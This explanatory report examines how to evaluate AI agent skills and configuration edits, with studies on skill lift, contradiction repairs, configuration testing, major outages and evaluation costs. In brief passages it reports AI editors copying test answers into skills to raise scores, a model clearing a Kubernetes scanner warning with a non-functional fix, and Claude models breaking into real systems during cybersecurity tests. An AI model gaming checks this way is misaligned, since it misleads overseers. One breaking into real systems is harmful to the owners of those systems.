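The differences add up to 1.20, so the lift is 1.20 / 6 = 0.20. Part of that is automatic, because an agent can't earn points for reading a skill that isn't installed. Kevin and colleagues therefore also report an outcome-only lift, the average of the two accuracy differences, which is 0.15 in this example.

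The choice of tasks determines which failures the comparison can find. ACES can generate four kinds of request for each skill. For the refund skill, they might be "Use the refund skill for order 5521", "I'd like to return these shoes", "I'm moving abroad on Friday and these shoes don't fit", and "Where is my parcel?" The second and third requests test whether the agent finds the skill when the user doesn't name it. The last is a negative control, which the agent should handle without the refund skill.

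Testing a skill alone cannot reveal conflicts with other skills. ACES can measure lift with the skill alone in the workspace and again with a fixed set of neighbors, and reports the difference as a "routing premium". Kevin and colleagues regard a premium near zero as a warning that the description may not distinguish the skill from its neighbors. This seems too strict, since a skill that works equally well with or without neighbors would also have a premium near zero. A clearly negative premium is a better reason to rewrite the description.

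### What the live runs found

The main analysis covers 947 paired cases from 58 skills and four agent harnesses. The average score rose from 0.5326 without the skill to 0.7460 with it, a mean lift of 0.2134 (95% confidence interval 0.1967 to 0.2301). Outcome-only lift was slightly lower, at 0.1799, so the gain doesn't come only from credit for opening the right file.

The 947 cases aren't independent, because many share a skill or a harness. When the researchers resampled whole skills instead of single cases, the interval widened only slightly, to 0.1898–0.2350. They also reconstructed most of the data and counted a case as a failure if only the run with the skill lacked a score. This lowered the lift in that data from 0.2153 to 0.1840. It is therefore fairly safe to say that these skills helped on average.

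Lift varied widely around the average. It was positive in 689 cases, zero in 171 and negative in 87. Mean lift was 0.3611 in OpenCode and 0.0896 in Terminus-2, although the harnesses didn't all run the same skills. In a separate test of five skills, the pass rate fell from 72.5% when the agent could see one skill to 55% when it could see 50, which suggests that adding more skills eventually makes it harder for the agent to select among them.

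Some of the negative results came from unstable runs. In others, the agent read the skill and then did worse, for instance by giving a truncated answer or skipping a verification step. One company skill for a multi-step workflow passed both the fixed rules, with a score of 82.8, and the judge, with a score of 75. But in one harness it lowered goal accuracy by 0.17 and the behavior check score by 0.33. The logs showed that the skill lacked guidance on checking back and retrying while an operation was pending.

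One case outside the main results shows that the default metrics can also miss failures. A public skill for cleaning agent transcripts had passed all 11 of its static checks and scored 89 out of 100 for quality. In a single live run, its script left a planted fake access key in an intermediate file, and the agent removed the key only from the final file. Both accuracy metrics gave full marks with and without the skill, but a custom grader that inspected the intermediate file found the key.

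Kevin and colleagues compared file scores with lift for the 62 skills that had both. The correlation with lift was −0.02 for the fixed rules and −0.03 for the judge's review. In this sample, a skill with a high file score was no more likely to help an agent than one with a low score.

### What a correlation near zero can support

A sample of 62 skills is too small to show that file checks are useless. The 95% intervals for the correlation run from −0.27 to 0.23 for the fixed rules and from −0.27 to 0.22 for the judge, so a strong relationship is unlikely, but a weak positive one is quite possible. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 would require nearly 200 skills.

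The structural scores also covered a narrow range, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points across the 145 skills. A narrow range weakens correlations. For example, a correlation of 0.40 across all drafts, good and bad, would fall to about 0.21 in a sample with half the spread. The skills had also been finished and stored in a repository or catalog, so the study provides little evidence about the main purpose of a file check, which is to catch skills with faults such as a broken header or a missing script. Such skills would probably have little or no lift. The study is more informative about ranking skills that already pass, where a score of 85 seems to be worth no more than a score of 75.

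Lift also depends on how much help the agent needed. Even a well-written skill has zero lift on a task the agent can already do. When the researchers kept the Codex harness but switched to a stronger model, scores without the skill rose and lift shrank, even though the skill was the same. A file score can't predict that part of the variation.

The graders also add uncertainty. Three of the six metrics rely on model judges, and Kevin and colleagues did not measure how well the judges of live runs agree with people or with one another. Random grading errors would make any real correlation between file scores and lift look weaker.

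For someone editing a skill, the most important limitation is that the reported results measure the value of having a skill. If the refund skill's lift is 0.20 and an edit reduces it to 0.12, the skill still helps, and a gate that requires positive lift would pass it. But the edit has made the agent worse by 0.08. Because the no-skill score is the same in both calculations, it cancels:

Lift(new) − Lift(old) = (W(new) − B) − (W(old) − B) = W(new) − W(old)

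The shop can therefore skip the runs without the skill and compare its two versions directly. A correlation across 62 different skills can't show whether fixing a fault improves a skill, because the fix might improve every one of them even if tidier skills aren't more useful than untidy ones.

### Repairing one fault at a time

In the October 2026 study of contradictions described earlier, Fan and colleagues did compare two versions of each skill. Their audit used four fixed checkers to compare things such as code structure and schemas, and five model-based checkers to look for conflicts in meaning. Two researchers then reviewed the findings. There were 1,182 confirmed contradictions, and about two-thirds of the 575 skills had at least one.

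In a skill for drawing charts, one passage lists version 6 of a graphics library as the version in use, while another lists version 7.9.0 as the default. The instructions also require the agent to sort the data before drawing, but an example script doesn't sort it. A simple program could find the version conflict, but finding the missing sort requires understanding both the instruction and the code.

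The researchers designed each of the 49 tasks to trigger one fault and made the smallest repair they could. A program graded the results without a model judge. Each model ran each task three times without the skill, three times with the original and three times with the repaired version.

| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without the skill | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.689 |
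| Average score with the original skill | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.870 |
| Average score with the repaired skill | 0.877 | 0.792 | 0.893 |
| Gain from the repair | +0.136 | +0.085 | +0.023 |
| Tasks that improved after the repair | 30 | 26 | 13 |
| Tasks that stayed the same | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| Tasks that got worse | 9 | 14 | 6 |

Even with the fault, the original skills raised scores by 0.18 to 0.21 on average, more than any of the repairs added. A gate that removes a skill over a contradiction would therefore probably do more harm than the contradiction. It makes more sense to keep the old version live while somebody fixes the new one.

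DeepSeek, which had the highest scores without any skill, often recovered from the fault, meaning that the faulty behavior occurred but the agent's final work still passed the relevant checks. It recovered in 56% of its runs, compared with 27% for Haiku and 22% for Qwen. The strongest current models may hardly be affected, but these results don't establish that, because all three models in the study are relatively small or inexpensive, and Qwen ran in a compressed form.

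Recovery also depended on the type of fault. Of the 97 runs in which an agent followed a fault and failed, 41 involved documentation that described something the code didn't do. Agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs where the documentation and code contradicted each other in meaning. One plausible reason is that an agent can notice conflicting statements as it reads, but has to inspect the script or its output to discover that a described feature is missing. If the refund skill's documentation says its script accounts for discount codes and the script doesn't, the agent may trust the number it gets back.

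Fan and colleagues report that the benefit of repairs is concentrated in those 97 runs, where scores rose by 0.366 on average. Part of this gain is built into the definition, because a run counted as "following" the fault only if a related check failed with the original skill and passed with the repaired one. The comparison across all 49 tasks doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that repairs help on average.

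Repairs also made agents do worse on between 6 and 14 tasks, depending on the model. Some of this was probably chance, since each average came from only three runs, but Fan and colleagues found that the large losses were concentrated in a few tasks. A repair changes what the agent reads, so it may also change how the agent approaches the task. Fixing a static finding is itself a skill edit and needs the same evaluation as any other.

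### What a static finding is worth

ACES found that an overall file score was a poor guide to a skill's usefulness, while Fan and colleagues found that fixing a specific, confirmed fault raised the average score for all three models, although only 69 of the 147 results for individual tasks improved. These results are compatible because a file score lumps a missing author field together with a missing script, whereas a finding identifies something that a developer can fix.

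The expected harm from a fault is roughly

P(a task reaches the fault) × P(the agent follows it) × the loss when it does

The repair study used tasks designed so that nearly every run would reach the faulty step. Haiku followed the fault and failed in 30% of its runs, losing about 0.37 points each time, so the expected loss was about 0.30 × 0.37 = 0.11. If only one refund conversation in 20 reaches the faulty step, the expected loss falls to about 0.006. With DeepSeek's 12% failure rate, it would be about 0.002. These estimates are rough, but they show why the number of contradictions in a skill is a poor measure of risk.

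However, a small average loss is also hard to detect by running the agent. The shop's 200 tasks would almost certainly miss a drop of half a percentage point, and they might include no case that reaches the faulty step. A file check examines that step every time. Static findings are therefore especially useful for rarely used instructions, where behavioral evaluation is weakest. The shop should fix a confirmed contradiction whenever the fix is easy, and block the edit if the fault could send money to the wrong person. A missing author field needs only a comment.

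### Skills that AI systems rewrite

AI systems can also edit skills using records of an agent's earlier failures, and they can produce many more versions than a developer would write by hand. *SkillNEO* (Ma, Miao et al., 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the skills for a task and keeps a version in use only if it scores well. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a similar system for agents that review and revise companies' financial disclosures. *SkillFoundry* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how to build new skills from scientific software, papers and databases.

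SkillNEO, FilingLoop and SkillFoundry all check files first, partly because a broken skill would waste a run. SkillNEO's validator confirms that referenced files exist, runs new Python scripts, and checks the syntax of scripts in other languages. FilingLoop's validator requires a valid header and the right role name. SkillFoundry runs each skill's test command and, where real data are expensive or unavailable, tests the skill on synthetic data. These are form checks as long as the result depends only on the script.

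A system that edits a skill to raise a test score may copy the answers into it, a risk that is less common with human edits. SkillNEO therefore rejects new text that shares a sequence of five words with private test material, and by default it also rejects edits that add 20 or more bare numbers. FilingLoop rejects company names and long passages copied from the reference answers. Filters like these can miss a paraphrase, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but they catch copying that a behavioral evaluation on the same tasks would miss, because a skill that contained the answers would score very well.

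The systems differ most in what happens after the file check. In SkillNEO, each surviving version gets one trial run, and the best three get two more. The live version gets three fresh runs, and by default a challenger must beat the live version's average. A tie on the main score can be enough if the challenger passes many more individual checks. A stricter setting requires the challenger to beat the earlier averages of the live and original versions too, which prevents a mediocre edit from winning because the live version had an unlucky batch of runs.

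A gate needs to keep a version that loses this comparison away from users, but it shouldn't delete the version for that reason alone, because the version can still be useful. In a task on detecting gravitational waves, one version scored zero despite passing eight of nine checks in every run. SkillNEO kept it as a starting point, and the next edit put the correct frequency setting beside the relevant steps and scored 100%. Across the searches that changed a skill, 45 low-scoring versions had a descendant that went live.

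SkillFoundry's second stage compares an agent with and without the new skill. If the advantage is weak or inconsistent, the system revises the skill and tests it again. A final review merges or discards skills that duplicate existing ones. Shen and colleagues describe this internal validation as a screening step, not as final evidence that a skill is useful.

FilingLoop does not test performance before its agents use new guidance. Its editor proposes guidance after each batch of up to 16 tasks, and the agents use it in the next batch if the text is valid. Scores on later tasks show whether the guidance helped, but only after the agents have used it. This is acceptable on a benchmark of historical filings, but for the shop it would mean trying each new refund procedure on every customer at once.

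FilingLoop's results were still positive overall. The agents with evolving guidance met 27.96% of the disclosure requirements, compared with 24.28% for the same system with fixed guidance. That comparison covers the whole series of edits in a single task order, so it can't show which edits helped or whether any did harm.

### What evaluation adds, and how far it transfers

Shen and colleagues report that SkillFoundry's skills raised an agent's average accuracy from 61.19% to 66.73% on a benchmark of six scientific datasets. The agent's code ran 100% of the time with and without the skills, so a gate that checked only whether the code ran would have missed the improvement. In a separate genetics task, agents without the skill often left out an option that filters the data. The program still ran and produced scores based on noisy genes.

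SkillNEO's gains are larger but harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 Mini's average score on 86 tasks rose from 49.1% to 66.4%. The system changed the skills for 41 of those tasks, and in fresh runs 29 of the 41 improved, 12 tied and none got worse. The fresh runs remove some of the luck in choosing the winning skills, but they used the same tasks and inputs as the development runs, so they don't show that the skills would work on new inputs. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation.

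The 12 ties also show that an edit can win during development without improving the skill. In 11 of them, the adopted version had beaten the live version but did no better than the original skill in the final runs. Some of these tasks had no room to improve, and the live version wasn't always the original. Even so, with only three runs per version, chance could easily have affected the results.

The same skills gave mixed results on another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its average on the 41 changed tasks rose from 63.9% to 74.4%, but seven tasks got worse. On an energy-pricing task, Mini's score rose from 66.7% to 100% with the new skill, while Luna's fell from 66.7% to 0%. Each of these scores is an average of only three runs, and Luna's results can vary widely between sets of that size. On a task about extracting formulas, Luna went from 100% to 0% between two sets of three runs with exactly the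 same skill. The energy-pricing result is a reason to run more tests on Luna before using the skill there, but it doesn't establish that the skill harms Luna's performance.

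## Configuration edits

Moving a skill from GPT-5.4 Mini to GPT-5.6 Luna, as Ma and colleagues did, can be a one-line configuration edit. Form checks can verify more about such a line than about a sentence in a prompt, because most settings have a type and a range or list of permitted values, which a program can check exactly.

Settings also have to fit together. Suppose the shop's model can handle 32,000 tokens per request, and the configuration allows 6,000 for the instructions, 22,000 for the conversation and 4,000 for the reply. A developer raises the reply limit to 6,000. That is an ordinary value, but the three limits now add up to 34,000, and requests will start to fail when a conversation gets long. A standard JSON schema can check each number but can't add them, so the shop needs a short program for the cross-field rule:

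instructions + conversation + reply ≤ 32,000

A quick trial would probably miss this fault, because short conversations still work. The program finds it in milliseconds.

### Three ways a setting can be wrong

A value can be invalid, so that the system can't use it as written. It can be valid but unsuitable, in which case the software works as designed and the team doesn't get what it wanted. Or it can be a reasonable value that exposes a bug, because it makes the program run code that nobody had tested. These invented examples are for the shop's agent:

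| Setting | Invalid value | Valid but unsuitable value | Valid value that exposes a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | "suport-model-2", which doesn't exist | A cheaper model that mishandles partial returns | A newer model that requests two tools at once, when the harness runs only one |
| Reasoning effort | "med" | "low", which is too little for complicated refunds | "high", which makes the harness time out, retry, and then act on both replies |
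| Tool permission | Access to "refund_tool", when the tool's name is "refund" | Permission to pay any refund without staff approval | No access to past refunds, which the harness treats as "no past refunds" |
| Context limit | 64,000 tokens for a model that accepts 32,000 | 4,000 tokens, which cuts off the start of long chats | 16,000 tokens, which triggers the trimming code for the first time, and the code deletes the system prompt |

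A form check can catch every invalid value if its rules are complete. It can catch an unsuitable value only if someone can write down what the shop wants. That is easy for staff approval but not for reasoning effort, where "low" might turn out to be fine. The lower default effort in Claude Code, which Anthropic reversed in 2026, was also a valid value.

A test can catch bugs that a configuration edit exposes if it runs the harness with the new value. A stub can usually replace the model in this test, because the fault is in ordinary code. The newer model is an exception, because a developer would write a stub that requests two tools at once only after learning that the model does this.

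Xu and Legunsen (2019), in *Configuration Testing*, illustrate the limits of validation with a setting that gives the location of a login key. A validator can confirm that the file exists, that the program may read it, and that the contents look like a key, but only a test can show that the key opens a session on another machine. They cite studies in which 46–62% of the misconfigurations that affected live systems had valid values.

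### Facebook's incidents

The evidence on how often each fault occurs comes from large conventional systems, and much of it is old. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), by Tang and colleagues, describes a company that changed its configuration thousands of times a day and had four safeguards. Validators checked configurations against rules that developers had written, and a colleague reviewed each change as if it were code. Changes that affected the website also went through automated tests in a sandbox. A canary test then applied the new configuration to a few live servers, for example 20, and then to a cluster of thousands. The test compared these servers with others on the old configuration, and a change could fail if, for example, users clicked on noticeably fewer links.

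Even so, 16% of high-impact incidents over three months involved configuration, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the paper. The paper sorts these incidents into easily detected mistakes (such as typos), load problems that are hard to predict, and faults rooted in the code. Xu and Legunsen report that the last group, valid changes that triggered bugs, accounted for 22% of configuration incidents, or about 3.5% of all the high-impact incidents (0.16 × 0.22). Validators could not have prevented all of the remaining 78% either, since a setting can overload a server without breaking any rule.

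These figures include only faults that got past the safeguards, not typos that a validator had already rejected, so they aren't evidence that validators do little. A team with no validators would probably have many more incidents from invalid values, so the shop shouldn't expect Facebook's proportions.

The canary tests also had weaknesses. In one case, an engineer released a change despite a canary test's rejection, and it caused crashes. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a review of the paper with the same title, asks whether canary tests would catch slow faults such as memory leaks, or damage to another service.

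Facebook's canary test took about ten minutes, which was long enough because the site had so much traffic. In ten minutes, a 2% rollout at the shop would include only one or two chats. Those might reveal a crash on startup, but they couldn't show whether the model handles returns as well at medium effort as at high effort.

### Running old tests with new values

Ordinary software tests use settings that a developer wrote into the test, so they show that the program works with those settings. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, replaced them with the values about to go live. They call the result a "ctest". The shop could write one for its context limit:

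```python
def test_long_chat_keeps_order_number():
    settings = load("new_settings.json")  # before: a fixed limit of 32000
    chat = make_chat(order=5521, messages=60)

    request = build_request(chat, settings)

    assert "5521" in request
```

This test passes with a limit of 32,000 tokens. It fails with a limit of 4,000 because the harness cuts off the start of the conversation, which includes the order number. The test is a form check because it doesn't run a model, but it catches a value that would pass schema validation.

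Sun and colleagues automatically converted existing tests into ctests. Their tool logs which settings each test reads and leaves out any whose value is fixed in the test itself. It then tries other valid values, such as half and double the default. If the test fails on one of them, the tool normally leaves that setting out as well, on the assumption that the test only makes sense for the default. This produced 7,974 ctests for five cloud systems. When a setting changes, only the tests that use it need to run.

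The researchers then reproduced 64 failures that users had reported. The configuration was wrong in 51 of them, and in the other 13 a valid value had exposed a bug. For example, switching on authorization in Hadoop, a data-processing system, made a maintenance operation fail because the authorization code didn't recognize that operation. The table compares ctests with two earlier tools. The figures for those tools are the most they could have caught, based on an analysis of their methods.

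| Method | Misconfigurations caught (of 51) | Exposed bugs caught (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Spellcheck, which checks value types | 3 | 0 |
| PCheck, which runs checks inside the deployed system | 41 | 0 |
| Ctests, converted automatically | 41 | 10 |
| Ctests, with some edited by hand | 51 | 11 |

Generating ctests also uncovered 14 unknown bugs, 12 of which had been in the software for over five years. AI settings are harder to check this way. Of the 62 failures that ctests caught, 58 were exceptions, meaning that the program stopped with an error. One was a hang, and only three were caught by tests that checked the program's behavior. Setting reasoning effort to medium doesn't raise an exception, so a ctest with a stub would pass.

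A second experiment supports this concern. The researchers planted 1,055 wrong values, and the automatically converted tests missed 300. In 74 of those cases, the software corrected the value or hid its effect, so there was nothing to observe. In the other 226, the tests either never triggered the effect or didn't check for it. One negative value severely slowed a storage system by making it compress its data after every small addition, but no test measured speed.

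Ctests also need an environment that matches the one the configuration was written for. The researchers counted no false alarms across 92 public configuration files, but 76 of the 85 values they judged erroneous were correct in their original environment. These values failed on the researchers' server because it had different files, addresses or software versions. A full run took from under two minutes to about two hours per file, depending on the system.

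*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) applies a similar idea to permissions. Its method runs the production program with its real configuration and data, isolated from live users, and tests it with requests from access logs or an administrator's list. The shop could replay last month's tool requests under the old and new permissions and review every difference. It should also list requests that must always fail, such as a refund to a stranger's card, since the agent may never have tried one.

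Network access is a permission too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents, which the company disclosed between July and September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told the tests were simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A short script that tried to reach an outside address before each test would probably have revealed the connection without running a model.

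### Language models as validators

Writing rules takes time, and large systems can have hundreds of settings. In *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023) used models to find the mistakes instead. Their tool, Ciri, gives a model the edited settings, some labeled examples of good and bad configurations, and a snippet of the code that uses each setting. It queries the model several times and takes the most common answer. With Claude 3 Opus, Ciri found 45 of 51 real misconfigurations. It was less effective on settings that depend on each other or on the software version, and its results were biased by how popular a setting was. Ciri does not cover bugs that valid values expose.

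Early trials with plain GPT-3.5 Turbo show why a team should keep its schema. In one case, the model accepted a value that wasn't among the permitted options listed in the file. In another, it rejected 0.01, a correct value, because the description suggested a percentage from 0 to 100 when the software expected a fraction. Current models would probably avoid many such errors, but a correct schema rules them out.

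Two studies from 2026 examine Kubernetes, which runs applications across many servers. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) reports that a model found substantially more misconfigurations than rule-based tools did. It compares how many each identified, which favors a tool with many false alarms unless someone confirms the findings. It also notes that the harm from a setting can depend on deployment details the model doesn't account for.

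*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) has models repair configuration files. A repair counts as successful if the file fits the schema and no longer triggers a scanner's warning. One such warning flags a missing liveness probe, a regular check that lets Kubernetes restart a program that has stopped responding. A model could clear the warning by adding a probe that calls the wrong address. The repair would count as successful, but Kubernetes would keep restarting a healthy program.

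Other projects check the configuration and then run it. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) has a model write templates for setting up cloud services, checks their format and then their schema, and, unlike most comparable tools, also deploys them. *AgenticDB* (2026) has a model propose database settings. A validator with fixed rules confirms that each setting exists, converts the units, and checks ranges and hardware limits. The system returns invalid proposals to the model for revision and runs a real workload with the valid ones.

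### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Two large outages began when software received a file it couldn't handle. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small content file to its software on customers' Windows machines, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate.

According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the template for such files defined 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had allowed anything in the last field, so the program never had to read it. The new file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. The validator had passed the file because its checks, like the template, were based on 21 values.

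CrowdStrike checked the file's form, but against the template rather than the program. Loading the file into the real software on a test machine, as a ctest does, would very likely have caused the crash there. A gradual rollout would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike later promised more testing and staged releases.

The outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, began on November 18, 2025, when engineers made a sensible change to a database's permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's bot detector uses a machine-learning model, and a configuration file lists the model's features, the traits of a request that help it distinguish bots from people. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes. The permissions change gave the query access to a second set of tables. Because the query didn't specify which set to use, it returned duplicate rows.

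The file grew past 200 features, the most that Cloudflare's traffic-handling software could accept. (The software normally used about 60. Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would have left it well under the limit, so one of these descriptions must be imprecise.) The newer version of the software detected the excess but could not handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, with no error message to explain why.

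This failure combines two of the faults in the table. The permission change was a valid edit that exposed a bug in the query, and the bug produced an invalid file. Cloudflare had a correct limit on the number of features, but the software applied it only after the file had reached every machine. A few lines of code that counted the features and looked for duplicates before distribution would have been a sufficient gate.

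The gradual rollout of the database change made the problem harder to diagnose. The file was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The team at first suspected an attack. Core traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare has since said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users.

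Both companies may have needed to respond quickly to new threats, and Cloudflare says that it has to distribute the feature file rapidly. That urgency is a fair reason not to wait days for results from a rollout, but counting rows takes a fraction of a second and would barely delay the response.

Software can also fall back on its last valid configuration when it receives a bad file. According to an article in acmqueue, Facebook's configuration system keeps the old configuration if an update is invalid, and alerts the operator. OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent, has a repair command that can restore the last good copy of its configuration and save the rejected one for inspection. Falling back is usually safer than crashing, but the alert is essential. If the shop lowers its refund limit to stop a fraud and the new file has a typo, the agent will keep paying refunds under the old limit until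 someone notices.

### Faults in AI serving

Companies that run language models also configure the software and hardware that serve the models. A fault in this configuration can change the output even if the weights, the prompt and the customer's settings stay the same.

Many of these faults don't cause a crash. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) sorts the causes of bugs in the programs that run models into five main groups, one of which is configuration. The study covered 929 bugs in five such programs, and over 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or a hang, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026).

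Anthropic had three serving faults at once in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

- A routing error related to context windows affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.
- A misconfiguration of servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
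- A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next tokens.

The routing error lasted longest. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with a greater impact in the last week. The company says detailed user reports helped it find the faults. The problem with Opus 4.1 ended sooner. An early notice, copied in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), attributes it to a new version of the serving software, which Anthropic rolled back after about two and a half days.

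Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run quality evaluations in more places. Both changes make sense because the faults affected only some requests on some machines, which may be why the evaluations had missed them. A fault that lowers the pass rate on affected requests from 95% to 70% would lower the overall rate by four points if it affected 16% of requests, but by only a quarter of a point if it affected 1%. In the second case, a suite of 200 tasks would include only about two affected requests, or none if it ran only on healthy servers.

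The problem was worse because Anthropic served Claude on three kinds of hardware. Each needs its own optimizations, so passing a check on one doesn't show that Claude works on the others. Users' complaints also varied by platform, and the overlapping faults made it hard to identify any single cause.

More evaluation may not be the best remedy for every fault. Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ quotes, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler bug. A software test could give the token-selection step a fixed list of probabilities and compare its choices with an exact calculation. The test would have to allow small differences because the step was approximate by design, but it could run on every type of chip after every change without a language model generating any text.

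Such a test might miss a routing error, which may appear only when real traffic reaches the wrong servers. Monitoring and quick rollback are more useful for these errors. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which reviews severe incidents at a very large model-serving system, found that operational action or automatic recovery resolved most of them without a code change.

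## The cost of behavioral evaluation and the smallest regression it can detect

A fault that lowers the pass rate by a quarter of a percentage point is hard to find even on the right servers, because an unchanged system's score can vary by several points between runs. The cost of an evaluation therefore depends on the size of this noise and the smallest regression the team wants to catch.

### Ten runs of the same agent

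In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software problems, without changing anything, to measure the noise. They tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across setups. In one harness, Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the problems on its worst attempt and 26.4% on its best. A developer who got the low score before an edit and the high score after it would have credited the edit with a five-point improvement.

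Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model always pick its most likely next token, didn't remove the noise. Rounding errors still vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can grow. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens and then worded its next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

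Those three models are weaker than the best current ones, but some newer models also score inconsistently from run to run. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark built on 32 web applications, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 varied about six times as much between runs as those of Claude Fable 5. This ratio is rough because it comes from only three runs per model.

Much of the noise comes from a subset of tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one agent on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. If task *i* passes with probability pᵢ, and tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a score over *n* tasks is

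√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

A task that always passes or always fails adds nothing to this sum. If each of the shop's 200 tasks passes 95% of the time, the standard deviation is 1.5 points. If 180 tasks always pass and 20 pass half the time, the average is still 95%, but the standard deviation is 1.1 points. In the second case, a new failure on one of the 180 reliable tasks would be strong evidence of a regression, while a failure on one of the other 20 would be weak evidence of one.

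### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old version passes a share p₁ of tasks and the new version a share p₂, and each runs on its own random sample of *n* tasks. The standard error of the measured difference is

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of reporting a real fall (80% power), the real fall must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that cutoff, or about 2.8 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

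n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 77%, this is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,940 runs per version and 5,880 in total. The approximations are standard, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) credits a 2024 paper by Evan Miller with setting them out for language models.

A paired comparison needs far fewer runs. Differences in task difficulty cancel, and only the tasks whose result changes affect the measured difference. If a share *d* of tasks changes result and the net fall is δ, the number of tasks is roughly

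n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

Suppose the results change on 10% of tasks, with 6.5% breaking and 3.5% starting to pass. The pass rate again falls by three points, but the team now needs about 870 tasks, or 1,740 runs, to detect it.

The assumption of 10% is realistic for some agents, such as GPT-5.2, whose result changed on 54 of 500 tasks in the test-writing experiment. Other agents are noisier. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks, which implies that about 22% of tasks would change result between two runs of the same agent. A paired comparison of such an agent would need nearly 2,000 tasks to detect the same three-point fall.

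The shop's suite is much smaller than either figure. With 200 paired tasks and 10% of results changing, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about six points. It would detect a three-point fall only 27% of the time.

The shop could run its 200 tasks several times each. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median noise level, detecting a two-point change takes about nine runs of the whole suite per version, and a one-point change takes 36. Repetition averages out random variation within each task, but it doesn't add new situations. If only three of the 200 tasks involve partial returns, the shop still has only three examples of them after ten repetitions. New tasks are usually more useful than repeats, if somebody can write good ones.

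To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure at least once, a team needs about 3/*r* runs, where *r* is the share of runs in which the failure occurs. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, that is about 3,000 runs of the new version alone.

### What the runs cost

Chen and colleagues paid about $1,600 for the 2,000 new runs in their experiment, or $0.80 each. At that price, detecting a fall from an 80% pass rate would cost roughly this much, with 80% power at the 5% level:

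| New pass rate | Runs on separate tasks | Price | Paired runs, if 10% of results change | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,180 | $1,750 | 630 | $500 |
| 77% | 5,880 | $4,700 | 1,740 | $1,390 |
| 78% | 13,000 | $10,400 | 3,920 | $3,140 |
| 79% | 51,200 | $40,900 | 15,700 | $12,600 |

To detect a regression half as large, a team has to spend roughly four times as much on behavioral evaluation. A syntactic validity check that runs in milliseconds costs almost nothing.

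The price of a run varies a lot. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one pass through the same 500 software problems at about $225 for a typical agent, or $0.45 per run. A short support chat should cost less than either figure because the agent doesn't have to read a codebase.

Prices also change. If the price of a run fell tenfold in a year, the $1,390 comparison would cost $139. A team's bill would probably fall more slowly, because teams tend to move to stronger models and give their agents longer tasks.

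For skills, Kevin and colleagues give a formula for the maximum number of runs:

runs = skills × agents × cases × attempts × 2

The factor of 2 is there because each case runs with and without the skill. Comparing the old and new versions of a skill takes the same number of runs. If the shop tests two skills with one agent, 20 cases and three attempts, it needs 2 × 1 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 240 runs, or $192 at $0.80 each. A company with 145 skills, four agents, five cases per skill and three attempts would need 17,400 runs, or about $13,900.

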